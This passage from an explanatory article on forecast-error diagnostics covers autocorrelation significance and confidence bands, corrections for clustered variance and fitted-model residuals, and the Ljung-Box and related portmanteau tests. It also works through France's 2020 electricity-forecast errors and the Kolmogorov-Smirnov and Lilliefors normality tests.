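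The choice of band can change whether a model is rejected. Hassler and colleagues regressed monthly changes in US inflation on unemployment, using 762 months from 1961 to 2024. The residuals were clearly autocorrelated, and remained so after they added the previous month's change in inflation. When they included a full year of past values of both variables, every spike fell inside the joint band, but the usual band would still have led them to reject the model. They plotted 28 lags at the 10% level, so even if the model was right, there was about a 95% chance that at least one spike would fall outside the usual band.

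### A band around zero is not a range for the autocorrelation

A significance band shows where the sample autocorrelation r_k would usually fall if the true autocorrelation were zero. A confidence band surrounds the sample values and shows which true autocorrelations are compatible with them. Hassler and colleagues point out that people often want the confidence band. For example, nobody seriously doubts that monthly inflation is autocorrelated, so testing whether its autocorrelation is zero isn't very informative.

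In the worked series, r_2 = 0.12 lies well inside the significance band. If the errors follow a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of about 0.30, Bartlett's formula gives r_2 a standard error of 0.107, so the 95% confidence interval for the true autocorrelation at lag 2 runs from about −0.09 to 0.33. That interval includes zero, but it also includes values as large as the autocorrelation that stood out at lag 1.

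For r_1, the formula gives a standard error of 0.095 and an interval from 0.11 to 0.49. Adding 0.30 times the latest error to the next forecast reduces the error variance only if the true autocorrelation is above 0.15. The correction reduces the variance by about 20% if the true value is 0.49, but increases it by about 2% if it is 0.11. The forecaster can therefore reasonably expect a gain, although a significant spike doesn't guarantee one.

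When a series has strong memory, the correct confidence interval for an autocorrelation can be much narrower or wider than ±1.96/√n. For an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.95, Hassler and colleagues calculate that the large-sample variance of √n·r_k is 0.098 at lag 1 and 5.35 at lag 10. The standard error of r_k is therefore less than a third of 1/√n at lag 1 and more than twice 1/√n at lag 10.

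Sampling errors at neighbouring lags are also correlated in such series. With a coefficient of 0.5, the sample autocorrelations at lags 4 and 5 have a correlation of about 0.8. If one is too high, the other probably is too, so a smooth wave across the plot can easily arise by chance.

A confidence band for the whole plot must account for many lags at once, just as a significance band must. In simulations with a coefficient of 0.5, 200 values and 10 lags, separate 90% intervals covered all ten true autocorrelations in only 52% of runs, while a joint band covered them in 89%. Even the joint band can fail when the record is short and the memory is strong. With a coefficient of 0.95 and 50 values, it covered all ten in only 45% of runs.

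### When the variance changes

The usual band also fails when large errors come in clusters, which Hassler and colleagues regard as normal for financial data. Suppose the best guess for the next error is always zero, whatever the past errors were, but its variance may depend on them. The products e_t × e_(t−k) are still uncorrelated with one another. But the variance of each product is no longer σ⁴. It is

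E[e_t² e_(t−k)²] = σ⁴ + Cov(e_t², e_(t−k)²).

The rest of the derivation goes through as before, so in large samples

variance of √n·r_k ≈ 1 + Cov(e_t², e_(t−k)²) / σ⁴.

If a large error tends to follow another large error, the covariance is positive and r_k varies more than the band allows for. In the earlier coin game with errors of size 1 or 3, the variance of √n·r_1 is about 1.5, and a 5% band gives a false alarm at lag 1 about 11% of the time.

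The standard model of clustering is autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, or ARCH. In an ARCH(1) process, the variance of the next error depends on the square of the last one:

variance of e_t, given the past = ω + α·e_(t−1)².

The error is a standard normal draw multiplied by the square root of this variance. If ω = 1 and α = 0.5, the next variance is 1 after an error of 0 and 9 after an error of 4.

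- The overall variance satisfies σ² = 1 + 0.5σ², so σ² = 2 and σ⁴ = 4.
- A normal variable's fourth moment is three times its squared variance. The expected fourth power m of the errors therefore satisfies m = 3 × E[(1 + 0.5e²)²] = 3 × (1 + 2 + 0.25m), which gives m = 36. The variance of the squared errors is 36 − 4 = 32.
- On average, half of any deviation in the last squared error carries over to the next, so the covariance of neighbouring squared errors is 0.5 × 32 = 16.

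The variance of √n·r_1 is therefore 1 + 16/4 = 5, so the correct 95% band at lag 1 is √5, or about 2.2, times as wide as the usual one. The usual band gives a false alarm about 38% of the time, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96/√5 = 0.88 in absolute value. The covariance halves with each further lag, so the variance is 3 at lag 2 and 2 at lag 3, with false alarms about 26% and 17% of the time.

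These rates hold for large samples. In a short record they are usually lower, because the rare bursts of very large errors that push the factor up to 5 often don't occur. If α is above about 0.58, the fourth moment is infinite, so the equation for m has no valid solution and the formula no longer applies.

A false alarm of this kind leads the forecaster to add a multiple of the last error to the next forecast. Errors from an ARCH process have no autocorrelation, so this correction can only make the point forecast worse.

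Stephen Taylor proposed a simple remedy in 1984: estimate the variance of the products from the products themselves. As Dalla and colleagues set it out, the band at lag k is

±1.96 × √(Σ (e_t − ē)²(e_(t−k) − ē)²) / Σ (e_t − ē)².

For example, suppose 98 of 100 errors are +1 or −1, and two consecutive errors are both +6. If the errors average zero and the other products of consecutive errors cancel out, r_1 is 36/170, or 0.21. This is outside the usual band of ±0.196, even though the entire spike comes from one pair of errors. The squared products are 36² for that pair, 6² for each of the two pairs on either side of it and 1 for each of the other 96 pairs, for a total of 1,464. Taylor's band is therefore ±1.96 × (√1,464)/170, or ±0.44, and the spike is well inside it.

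Dalla and colleagues proved that this band has the right coverage in large samples even if the overall variance also drifts over time. Their proof still assumes that the conditional mean of the next error is zero, which is a stronger condition than zero autocorrelation.

Hassler and colleagues combine a similar estimate with a wider multiplier for many lags. They tested this robust joint band on errors from a GARCH model, a relative of ARCH in which the next variance also depends on the current variance, again aiming for false alarms in 10% of runs. With 10 lags, the ordinary joint band's false alarm rate rose with more data, from 6.9% with 50 values to 17.1% with 200 and 18.7% with 800. The robust band's rates were 6.9%, 11.8% and 11.1%. With 25 lags, its rate for 200 values rose to 18.6%.

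The robust band has less power than the ordinary joint band when the variance is constant. With 50 values, 10 lags and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.25, it detected the autocorrelation in 8.3% of runs, against 18.1% for the ordinary band. With 200 values the rates were closer, at 77.4% and 82.6%. Hassler and colleagues recommend the robust band when the variance is likely to change a lot, as it does in most financial series, and the ordinary joint band for many macroeconomic series.

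Their example with daily stock returns shows how much this can matter. The returns, measured in excess of a risk-free interest rate, run from January 2006 to April 2026 and can serve as the errors of a forecaster who predicts the average return every day. Many of the autocorrelations fell well outside both the usual band and the ordinary joint band, which would suggest that past returns help predict future ones at many lags. But only the first autocorrelation fell outside the robust joint band, by a tiny margin.

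### Residuals of a fitted autoregression

The problems described so far mostly make the band too narrow. But for residuals of a fitted autoregression, the band is too wide at the first few lags, so real autocorrelation can fall inside it and go unnoticed.

Fitting a first-order autoregression by least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the previous value of the series. Because that value includes the previous disturbance, the fit also removes part of any chance correlation between neighbouring disturbances. If the true coefficient is zero, the previous value is just the previous disturbance, so the fit brings the residual autocorrelation at lag 1 almost exactly to zero. If the true coefficient is large, the previous value also contains much from earlier disturbances, and the fit removes less of the chance correlation.

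Hassler and colleagues give the size of the effect. If the true coefficient is φ and the disturbances have constant variance, then for the residuals

variance of √n·r_k ≈ 1 − (1 − φ²)·φ^(2(k−1)).

At lag 1, the variance of r_k is φ²/n. With φ = 0.5, the standard deviation of r_k is 0.50/√n at lag 1, 0.90/√n at lag 2 and 0.98/√n at lag 3, so the usual value of 1/√n is nearly right by lag 3. Dufour describes the general result, which Box and Pierce published in 1970, that once p coefficients have been fitted, the first K residual autocorrelations can vary in only K − p independent directions.

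In another simulation, Hassler and colleagues fitted a first-order autoregression to series of 200 values and checked the errors for autocorrelation at lag 1. When this model was correct, with a coefficient of 0.5, the uncorrected 10% band gave a false alarm in only 0.2% of runs. When the true process also had a coefficient of 0.125 on the value two steps back, the uncorrected band detected the missing term in 8.4% of runs, compared with 45.9% for a corrected band. This matters because autocorrelated errors in a regression on past outcomes generally distort the estimated coefficients, even in large samples.

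The same applies if the forecaster in the worked series fits an autoregression to the 100 errors, obtains a coefficient of 0.30 and plots the residuals to check whether the autocorrelation is gone. At lag 1 the band should be about ±0.06, not the usual ±0.196. A spike of 0.12 would fall inside the usual band even though it is about four standard errors from zero.

In the lecture notes *25 Spring 439/639 TSA*, Kushnarev (2025) acknowledges that the 1/n variance is incorrect for residuals but uses it as a rule of thumb. That is reasonable at long lags, and Hassler and colleagues prove that the uncorrected joint band is at least safe against false alarms when the variance is constant. But the corrected and uncorrected bands can disagree, as they did when Hassler and colleagues refitted their inflation model with a year of past values to data from 1985 onwards. The residual autocorrelation at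 lag 4 fell just outside the corrected band but inside the uncorrected one.

A regression doesn't need the correction if its explanatory variables include no past outcomes and are unrelated to the errors at all lags, because the residual autocorrelations then behave in large samples like those of the true errors. The correction also doesn't apply to out-of-sample errors, because the forecaster did not choose the coefficients to fit them.

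## What do tests that combine many lags add?

A weak pattern spread over many lags can be hard to see in a plot of the autocorrelations. Suppose a forecaster has 100 errors, and the autocorrelation at each of the first ten lags is 0.15. Every spike lies inside the usual band of ±0.196, but ten positive spikes of that size would be very unlikely if the errors were uncorrelated. Portmanteau tests combine the autocorrelations at several lags into one statistic with a single p-value.

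### The Box-Pierce and Ljung-Box statistics

For independent and identically distributed errors, the values of √n·r_k at different lags behave in large samples like independent standard normal variables. Box and Pierce proposed in 1970 to add up their squares over the first m lags:

Q = n × Σ r_k².

A sum of m independent squared standard normals has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. Its mean is m and its variance is 2m. The tester rejects the hypothesis of no autocorrelation if Q is above the 95th percentile of that distribution.

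In short records, the Box-Pierce Q tends to be too small. In 1978 Ljung and Box therefore divided each squared autocorrelation by the more accurate variance introduced earlier, which gives

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ r_k² / (n − k).

This is now the usual version. For the ten autocorrelations of 0.15, Q is 24.3 and the critical value is 18.3, so the test rejects the hypothesis of no autocorrelation even though no single autocorrelation stands out.

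The worked series of 100 errors had autocorrelations of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05. With m = 3, the three lags contribute 9.27, 1.50 and 0.26, so Q is about 11.0, with most of it coming from lag 1. This exceeds the critical value of 7.8, and the p-value is about 1%.

Pooling lags is less useful when one lag dominates. Hassler and colleagues simulated series of 200 values with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.25. The Ljung-Box test detected the autocorrelation in 75% of runs with 10 lags and 60% with 25, while their joint band detected it in 83% and 74%.

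In the same simulations, with 50 independent errors, 25 lags and an intended false alarm rate of 10%, the Box-Pierce test rejected in 2.4% of runs and the Ljung-Box test in 13.8%. Ljung and Box's correction therefore overshoots when the number of lags is large relative to the number of errors.

### Degrees of freedom

If the errors are residuals from a fitted ARMA model with p autoregressive terms and q moving average terms, the tester should compare Q with a chi-squared distribution with m − p − q degrees of freedom. Fitting the model restricts how the residual autocorrelations can vary, so their squares add up to less. If the forecaster fits a first-order autoregression to the worked series and tests its residuals at three lags, the critical value falls from 7.8 to 6.0.

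The model's constant doesn't count towards the number of parameters subtracted from the test's degrees of freedom. Estimating it shifts each autocorrelation by only about 1/n, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 1/√n. In Amarjit's forum thread *ARIMA*, a co-author of the OTexts textbook explains that Ljung and Box's original paper left the constant out, and that the textbook had to change its examples. The co-author adds that it is not clear how much to subtract for models outside the ARMA family.

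Even for ARMA models, the subtraction is an approximation. For the residuals of a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ, the formulas in Hassler and colleagues imply that in large samples Q behaves like a chi-squared variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom plus φ^(2m) times the square of another independent standard normal variable. With three lags, the weight on this extra term is a negligible 0.016 when φ = 0.5, but it rises to 0.53 when φ = 0.9, and a 5% test then gives false alarms about 7% of the time.

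The Ljung-Box test can give many more false alarms with seasonal models. Boubacar Maïnassara and Ilmi Amir (2019), in *Distribution of residual autocorrelations for multiplicative seasonal ARMA models*, simulated a model with one ordinary moving average coefficient and one seasonal coefficient at lag 12. The errors were independent and the model was correct. At four lags, the standard 5% test rejected the model in 21% of runs with 500 values and 14% of runs with 2,000. Much of the excess arises because the test subtracts two degrees of freedom. At four lags it should subtract only one, because the seasonal coefficient only affects residual autocorrelations at lag 12 and beyond. That mistake alone raises the false alarm rate to about 11%.

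A tester who checks the out-of-sample errors of someone else's model should use m degrees of freedom, without subtracting the number of parameters in that model. McElroy and Monsell (2012), in *The Multiple Testing Problem for Box-Pierce Statistics*, show that the subtraction arises solely from estimating parameters on the data under test, so it does not apply to any parameter fixed in advance. If the other forecaster estimated the coefficients badly, the errors may really be autocorrelated, and the test should be able to detect that.

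The Python library statsmodels subtracts nothing from the test's degrees of freedom by default. This is right for someone else's forecasts, but it makes the test too lenient for the residuals of an ARMA model.

### How many lags to include

Each extra lag raises the critical value, even if it adds no evidence of autocorrelation. If all further autocorrelations in the worked series were exactly zero, Q would stay at 11.0 while the critical value rose to 31.4 at 20 lags. The p-value would then be about 0.95, although the same spike led to a clear rejection with three lags.

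Sample autocorrelations are never all exactly zero. If those at later lags vary as they would for independent errors, each adds about 1 to Q on average. The last column of the table shows how often the test would then reject, given the three observed autocorrelations.

| Lags | Critical value | Q if later autocorrelations are zero | Chance of rejection if they vary by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 100% |
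| 5 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 98% |
| 10 | 18.3 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 31.4 | 11.0 | 26% |

A test that includes too few lags can miss a pattern. For example, a test of the first ten lags of weekly errors can't detect a yearly pattern at lag 52. Testers usually include all the lags up to the seasonal one, but they could instead choose a few in advance, such as 1, 2 and 52, and add up only their terms. For independent errors in a long record, the sum for those three lags has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

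Published rules for the number of lags differ by a factor of two for the worked series of 100 errors. MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test* suggests about ln n lags, which is 5. According to R Documentation's *checkresiduals*, that R function uses the smaller of 10 and n/5, which is 10. For seasonal data, it uses the smaller of two full seasons and n/5. JDemetra+'s *Ljung-Box test* uses two years of lags, which is 24 for monthly data and 8 for quarterly data.

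Two simulation studies tested how many lags can be used before the chi-squared approximation becomes inaccurate. Burns (2002), in *Robustness of the Ljung-Box Test and its Rank Equivalent*, generated 10,000 series without autocorrelation for each combination of distribution and length. If the approximation is accurate, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For normal series of 100 values, they were spread evenly with 5 lags but not with 15 or 50. For series of 1,000 values, even 50 lags caused no detectable problem. Burns concludes that the test starts to deteriorate when the number of lags exceeds about 5% of the length of the series.

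Hyndman considers that limit too strict in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test* (2014). A tester who rejects at 5% needs the p-value to fall below 0.05 in 5% of cases, and it doesn't matter whether the p-values between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 are evenly spread. Hyndman generated 10,000 normal white noise series for each of four lengths and counted the rejections. With 10 lags, the 5% test rejected about 6.5% of the time for series of 50 values and about 6% for series of 100. For series of 20 values, the results were reasonable up to about 5 lags. For series of 1,000 values, even 100 lags distorted the rejection rate only a little.

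Hyndman's criterion is the relevant one for a tester with a fixed threshold. But both studies are about how many lags are safe against false alarms, and the table above shows that a safe number can still be a poor choice. For non-seasonal one-step errors, five lags would usually be enough for a record of 100.

A tester who tries several values of m and reports the most striking result will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. Some programs make this easy. McElroy and Monsell note that the US Census Bureau's seasonal adjustment software printed Ljung-Box statistics for every number of lags up to 24. They find the problem smaller than one might expect, because the statistics overlap and so tend to agree. The one for 12 lags, for example, contains all the terms of the one for 11. They also derive joint critical values for testers who want to use the whole sequence.

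### Two tests for regressions

The Durbin-Watson test, from the early 1950s, checks only lag 1. Its statistic is

d = Σ (e_t − e_(t−1))² / Σ e_t²,

which is approximately 2(1 − r_1). A value near 2 indicates no autocorrelation at lag 1, a value near 0 strong positive autocorrelation and a value near 4 strong negative autocorrelation. With r_1 = 0.30, d is about 1.4.

Durbin and Watson worked out critical values for the residuals of a regression with an intercept and independent normal errors. The exact critical value depends on the explanatory variables, so their tables give a lower and an upper bound. For 100 observations and one explanatory variable, a 5% test against positive autocorrelation rejects if d is below 1.65, does not reject if above 1.69, and is inconclusive in between. The test is not valid if the explanatory variables include past outcomes, because the fit then pulls r_1 towards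 zero and d towards 2.

The Breusch-Godfrey test, from 1978, covers several lags at once and was designed to allow for past outcomes among the explanatory variables. The tester regresses the residuals on all the explanatory variables of the original model and on the last m residuals. The tester then multiplies the number of observations by R², the share of variance that this second regression explains, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom need no reduction for fitted parameters, because including the original variables already allows for the effect of the fit. The ordinary version assumes that the conditional variance is constant.

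Errors from someone else's forecasts come without explanatory variables, so the second regression contains only a constant and the past errors. In the worked series with three lags, R² is about 0.091 and n × R² is about 9.1, which is still above 7.8. It is lower than the Ljung-Box value of 11.0 because the regression counts only what the second lag adds to the first. The Ljung-Box test counts the autocorrelation of 0.12 at lag 2 in full, although most of it results from the autocorrelation at lag 1.

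### Errors that are uncorrelated but dependent

The chi-squared distribution is the right reference for Q only if each √n·r_k has a variance of 1, and this condition fails when large errors cluster. For the earlier ARCH process with α = 0.5, these variances are 5, 3 and 2 at the first three lags, so Q over three lags averages 10 in large samples instead of 3. A 5% test, whose critical value is 7.8, rejects nearly half the time even though the errors have no autocorrelation.

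In this situation Q behaves like a weighted sum of squared normals, here with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the sample autocorrelations are also correlated with one another, the weights are the eigenvalues of n times their covariance matrix. One kind of robust test leaves Q unchanged, estimates these weights from the data and uses them to compute a new critical value.

Another kind, the self-normalised test, avoids estimating the covariance matrix. It scales the autocorrelations by how much running totals of the products e_t × e_(t−k) vary over the record, and uses published critical values. Boubacar Maïnassara and Ilmi Amir compared both kinds with the standard Ljung-Box test on a correctly specified seasonal model with a period of 4. The table gives false alarm rates for 2,000 values and an intended rate of 5%. In the ARCH columns, α is 0.45.

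| Lags | Standard test, independent errors | Standard test, ARCH errors | Estimated weights, ARCH errors | Self-normalised, ARCH errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 19.9% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 5.9% | 13.9% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 12 | 4.6% | 11.4% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 9.4% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Both robust tests control false alarms, but the self-normalised one can lose a lot of power. With 500 values, ARCH errors and 20 lags, it detected an omitted autoregressive term with a coefficient of 0.8 in 51% of runs, against 95% for the test with estimated weights.

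In the table, the standard test's false alarm rate falls as the number of lags grows. A theorem in *Testing for White Noise Under Unknown Dependence and Its Applications to Goodness-of-Fit* (Shao, 2009) helps to explain why. Under the theorem, the usual reference distribution remains valid for uncorrelated but dependent errors if the number of lags grows faster than log n but more slowly than √n, where n is the length of the record. The theorem does not apply to a fixed number of lags.

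For example, in an ARCH process with α = 0.3, the extra variance is 0.82 at lag 1, 0.25 at lag 2 and 0.07 at lag 3, and it adds up to only about 1.2 over all lags. That matters a good deal with three lags, where a chi-squared variable has a standard deviation of 2.4, but much less with 20 lags, where the standard deviation is 6.3.

This is of limited help in practice. Shao's proof requires the errors to have a finite eighth moment, which Shao concedes is a strong condition. For an ARCH(1) process with normal draws, that condition holds only if α is below about 0.31, so the proof doesn't cover the simulation above. Adding lags also dilutes the evidence from the first few, as in the worked series.

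Dalla and colleagues build a robust test from Taylor's band. They divide each autocorrelation by its robust standard error to get a t-statistic for each lag. Taylor had suggested adding up the squares of these statistics, but that is valid only if the products e_t × e_(t−k) at different lags are uncorrelated. Dalla and colleagues therefore estimate the correlations between the products and allow for them in the sum. They set any correlation to zero unless it is significant at the 1% level, because a large matrix of noisy estimates would make the test unreliable.

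Hassler and colleagues' results show why that precaution is sensible. They tested GARCH errors with an intended false alarm rate of 10%. With 10 lags, the Ljung-Box test's actual rate rose from 13% with 50 values to 20% with 200 and 27% with 800. A robust Box-Pierce test without the 1% rule had rates of 16%, 11% and 13%. But with 25 lags and 50 values, the robust test rejected in 98% of runs, and at almost the same rate when the errors were independent. It had to estimate the relations among 25 autocorrelations from only 50 errors.

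Dependence can cause false alarms, but it can also make the standard tests reject far too rarely. Boubacar Maïnassara and Ursu (2024) found this in models of several seasonal series at once, in *Diagnostic checking of periodic vector autoregressive time series models with dependent errors*.

Very heavy tails can make the test unreliable even if the errors are independent. If a series contains two enormous errors, they inflate the denominator of every r_k, so nearly all the autocorrelations shrink towards zero and the p-value moves towards 1. Once m reaches the distance between the two errors, their product enters the sum and the p-value drops sharply. In Burns's simulations, moderately heavy tails did little harm in series of 1,000 values or more, but for the Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance, the p-values were badly wrong even with 10,000 values. Chen (2002) is more pessimistic,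 reporting in *On the Robustness of Ljung-Box and McLeod-Li Q Tests* that heavy tails distort both the size and the power of the test.

Burns's remedy is to replace each error with its rank in the series and run the ordinary Ljung-Box test on the ranks. Heavy tails did not affect this version, and it lost very little power when the data were normal. Burns fitted a model of changing variance to 4,292 daily returns of the S&P 500 and tested the squared standardised residuals, which have very heavy tails, at 15 lags. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.994, which suggests a nearly perfect model, but the rank test gave 0.0012.

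### Detectable and important: France's electricity forecasts in 2020

With a large record, the test has the opposite problem and rejects for autocorrelations that hardly matter. In *How to statistically test the residuals from forecasted data?*, clementbm analysed the 17,568 errors from day-ahead forecasts of French electricity consumption for every half-hour of 2020. The errors averaged 0.12 gigawatts (GW), with a standard deviation of 1.11 GW. The largest, about 10 GW, came in mid-March, as France went into its first lockdown.

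The autocorrelations of these errors declined slowly and peaked again at 24 hours. The Ljung-Box statistic for 96 lags, or two days, was 142,969, against a critical value of about 120. Then clementbm fitted a seasonal ARMA model to the errors, with five ordinary coefficients and one seasonal coefficient at a lag of 48 half-hours, and tested the residuals.

| | Forecast errors | Residuals of the seasonal model |
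|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.11 GW | 0.37 GW |
| Ljung-Box Q, 96 lags | 142,969 | 1,465 |
| Ljung-Box Q, 144 lags | 143,366 | 1,875 |

The model removed 89% of the variance, and the plot of the residual autocorrelations looked like noise apart from a spike at lag 49. But the test on 96 lags still rejected, with clementbm reporting a p-value of around 10⁻²⁴³. The critical value for that test is about 113, after subtracting six degrees of freedom.

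That p-value shows that some autocorrelation is almost certainly present, but not how large it is. In a long record, Q is roughly n × Σ r_k², so dividing Q by n gives roughly the sum of the squared autocorrelations. For the residuals, this is 1,465/17,568, or 0.083. If all 96 lags contributed equally, each autocorrelation would be about 0.03 in size. When autocorrelations are this small, the sum of their squares is roughly the share of the variance that a further linear correction could remove. Removing that 8% would reduce the standard deviation by about 4%, from 0.37 to 0.36 GW.

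With 17,568 errors the usual band is only ±0.015, so a single autocorrelation of 0.02 is significant even though correcting for it would remove only 0.04% of the variance. With 100 errors, an autocorrelation of 0.15 is not significant, but correcting for it would remove over 2%. Hyndman expects any model's residuals to fail the test once there are enough data, and thinks the useful question is whether someone can find a better model. According to JDemetra+, the test also sometimes fails to reject a model that fits poorly.

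The French p-values also overstate the evidence somewhat. The squared residuals also failed a Ljung-Box test, which suggests that large errors cluster, and this makes the critical value of 113 too low. Clustering would have to inflate Q about thirteenfold to explain the whole result, which seems unlikely for an average over 96 lags. Two other tests, which count turning points and rising pairs of values, did not reject independence, and clementbm labels the residuals "now independent" on that basis. But those tests detect different patterns, so passing them doesn't cancel the Ljung-Box evidence.

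The fall from 1.11 to 0.37 GW also doesn't measure how much the day-ahead forecaster could have improved, because the seasonal model predicts each error from errors as recent as half an hour earlier, which nobody knew the day before. Even an optimal day-ahead forecaster's errors would be correlated from one half-hour to the next, so the very large first Q doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were poor. The peak at 24 hours is more relevant, because some of the errors from about a day earlier are already known when a new forecast is made. To measure the possible improvement, one would have to fit a correction that uses only errors known at that point and test it on later data.

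## How do the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Lilliefors tests check for a normal distribution?

The multiplier 1.96 in the standard 95% prediction interval comes from the normal distribution, so a forecaster who uses it may want to check whether the errors are normal. A histogram gives a first impression, but its shape depends on the chosen bar width. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test avoids this choice by comparing, for every value x, the share of errors at or below x with the share expected under a hypothesised distribution. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.

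### Computing the largest gap

The empirical distribution function, S(x), is the share of the n errors that are less than or equal to x. Its graph is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1, with a step of 1/n at each error. If F(x) is the share that the hypothesised distribution places at or below x, the test statistic is

D = the largest value of |S(x) − F(x)| over all x.

Suppose a temperature forecaster states in advance that the errors, in degrees, will be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The next six errors, sorted, are −1.1, −0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.6. Plotting the fraction of errors at or below each value gives a staircase that steps up at each error. Between errors the staircase is flat while the cumulative normal curve keeps rising, so the largest gap between them always occurs at one of the errors, either just before the step or just after it, and the tester has to check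 both sides.

| Error | Normal curve | Share before step | Share after step | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 0.136 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.136 | 0.031 |
| −0.2 | 0.421 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.254 | 0.087 |
| 0.4 | 0.655 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.322 | 0.155 |
| 0.7 | 0.758 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.258 | 0.091 |
| 1.0 | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.175 | 0.008 |
| 1.6 | 0.945 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.112 | 0.055 |

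D is the largest gap, 0.322, which occurs just before the step at 0.4. Checking only the right-hand column would wrongly give 0.155.

*The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit* (Massey, 1951) gives 0.521 as the 5% critical value for six observations. The errors pass the test, but a sample this small would pass with almost any distribution.

### Why the hypothesised distribution doesn't matter

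Massey's table has one column of 5% values, which applies whether the hypothesised distribution is normal, uniform or any other continuous distribution. This works because each error e can be converted to u = F(e), the share of the hypothesised distribution that lies below e. If the hypothesis is true, u is below 0.3 exactly when e falls in the lowest 30% of the distribution, which happens 30% of the time. The same holds for every other share, so the u values are uniform between 0 and 1. *EDF Statistics for Goodness-of-Fit* (Stephens, 1972) uses this fact to treat every test of a fully specified distribution as a test of uniformity.

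Replacing e with u keeps the errors in the same order, so the staircase's steps stay at the same heights. It stretches or squeezes parts of the horizontal axis but leaves every vertical gap unchanged. D is therefore the largest gap between the staircase of n uniform values and a straight diagonal line, so its distribution depends only on n.

At any single point, S(x) is a sample proportion with a standard deviation of √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). This is largest in the middle of the distribution, where it equals 0.5/√n. If the tester looked only at the middle, the 5% limit for the gap would be 1.96 × 0.5/√n, or 0.98/√n. Because D is the largest gap anywhere, its limit has to be higher, just as a joint band for many autocorrelations has to be wider than a band for one. In large samples,

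probability that √n·D exceeds d ≈ 2·exp(−2d²),

which is accurate when the probability is small. Setting it to 0.05 gives d = √(ln 40 / 2) = 1.36. The large-sample 5% limit is therefore 1.36/√n, or 0.136 for 100 errors.

The same number gives a confidence band for the true distribution. Massey explains that with 100 errors, one can be 95% sure that the staircase stays within 0.136 of the true curve everywhere. This band is loose in the tails. If 3 of the 100 errors were below −2, the true share could be as high as 16.6% and still lie within the band.

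### When the tester fits the curve to the errors

The temperature forecaster specified a mean and a standard deviation in advance. Most forecasters don't have these values and want to know only whether their errors follow some normal distribution. They can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the errors, but Massey's table is then wrong.

The six temperature errors have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.95. If the tester uses a normal curve with those values, the largest gap is again just before the step at 0.4, but the curve there is at 0.5 instead of 0.655. D falls from 0.322 to 0.167, although the errors are the same, because the tester fitted the curve to them.

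This happens with normal errors in general. Suppose that the true distribution is standard normal, and consider the gap at zero. If a sample happens to contain too many positive errors, S(0) is below one half. But the average error in such a sample is usually positive too, which shifts the fitted curve to the right and lowers its height at zero as well. That height is approximately 0.5 − 0.40ē, where 0.40 is the slope of the normal distribution function at its centre, so

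gap at zero ≈ (S(0) − 0.5) + 0.40ē.

The first term has a variance of 0.25/n and the second a variance of 0.16/n. The two terms tend to have opposite signs, and their covariance of −0.16/n counts twice. The variance of the gap is therefore about 0.09/n, compared with 0.25/n for a curve fixed in advance, so the typical gap in the middle is 40% smaller.

Massey expected this effect and ran a small experiment to gauge it. He drew 100 samples of ten values from a normal distribution and fitted a straight line to each by eye on probability paper, on which normal data lie roughly along a straight line. The 95th percentile of D was 0.29, while the table's value was 0.41. Only one of the 100 samples had a D above the table's 20% limit.

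Later, larger simulations agree. According to Stephens, when the tester estimates both the mean and the variance, D exceeds 1.035/√n in 1% of large normal samples. Massey's 20% limit is higher, at 1.07/√n, so a test meant to reject normal errors 20% of the time rejects them less than 1% of the time, and the 5% test almost never rejects them.

More data do not fix this, because the correct limit and the wrong one both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. *Empirical distribution of k-word matches in biological sequences* (2008) reports a simulation of 10,000 normal samples of 2,500 values each. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, when the tester specified the mean and variance in advance, but they clustered towards 1 when the tester estimated both from each sample. *A Cautionary Note on the Use of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for Normality*, written for climate researchers,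 also stresses that the problem is not confined to small samples, and describes the resulting errors as systematic and drastic.

This mistake is easy to make without noticing. Many testers standardise the errors, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, and then use a standard routine to compare the results with a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The routine calculates the p-value as if the mean and standard deviation had been fixed in advance, but the tester estimated both from the errors. Standardising doesn't change D, which is the same as when the original errors are compared with a normal distribution that has their average and standard deviation. R Documentation's *Lilliefors (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) test for normality* warns that R's ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov function gives the right D in this situation but the wrong p-value.

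The commercial statistics package SPSS had the same problem. One menu led to a version of the test that allowed for the estimated parameters, while two others led to versions that did not. Until version 21.0.0.1, users could get two very different p-values for the same data, as IBM's *K-S test of normality in NPAR TESTS and NPTESTS* explains.

Estimating the mean and standard deviation from an earlier batch of errors has the opposite effect, making the ordinary table reject normal errors too often. The chance error in the earlier average is unrelated to the new errors, so it adds to the gap between the empirical and fitted distributions rather than cancelling part of it. If both batches contain n errors, the variance of the gap at zero rises to about 0.41/n.

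When the tester has fitted the curve to the data, a pass under the ordinary table is uninformative, but a rejection can still be useful. Massey points out that if D exceeds the limit even after this fitting, the tester can safely conclude that the distribution is not normal. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) still lists using estimated parameters as a common misuse of the test, along with applying it to data that are not independent over time.

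### Lilliefors's table

Nobody could derive the correct distribution of D analytically, so Lilliefors and, independently, the statistician van Soest found it by simulation in 1967. For a given number of errors, n, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw n values from a standard normal distribution.
2. Standardise them with their own average and standard deviation, exactly as a tester would standardise real errors.
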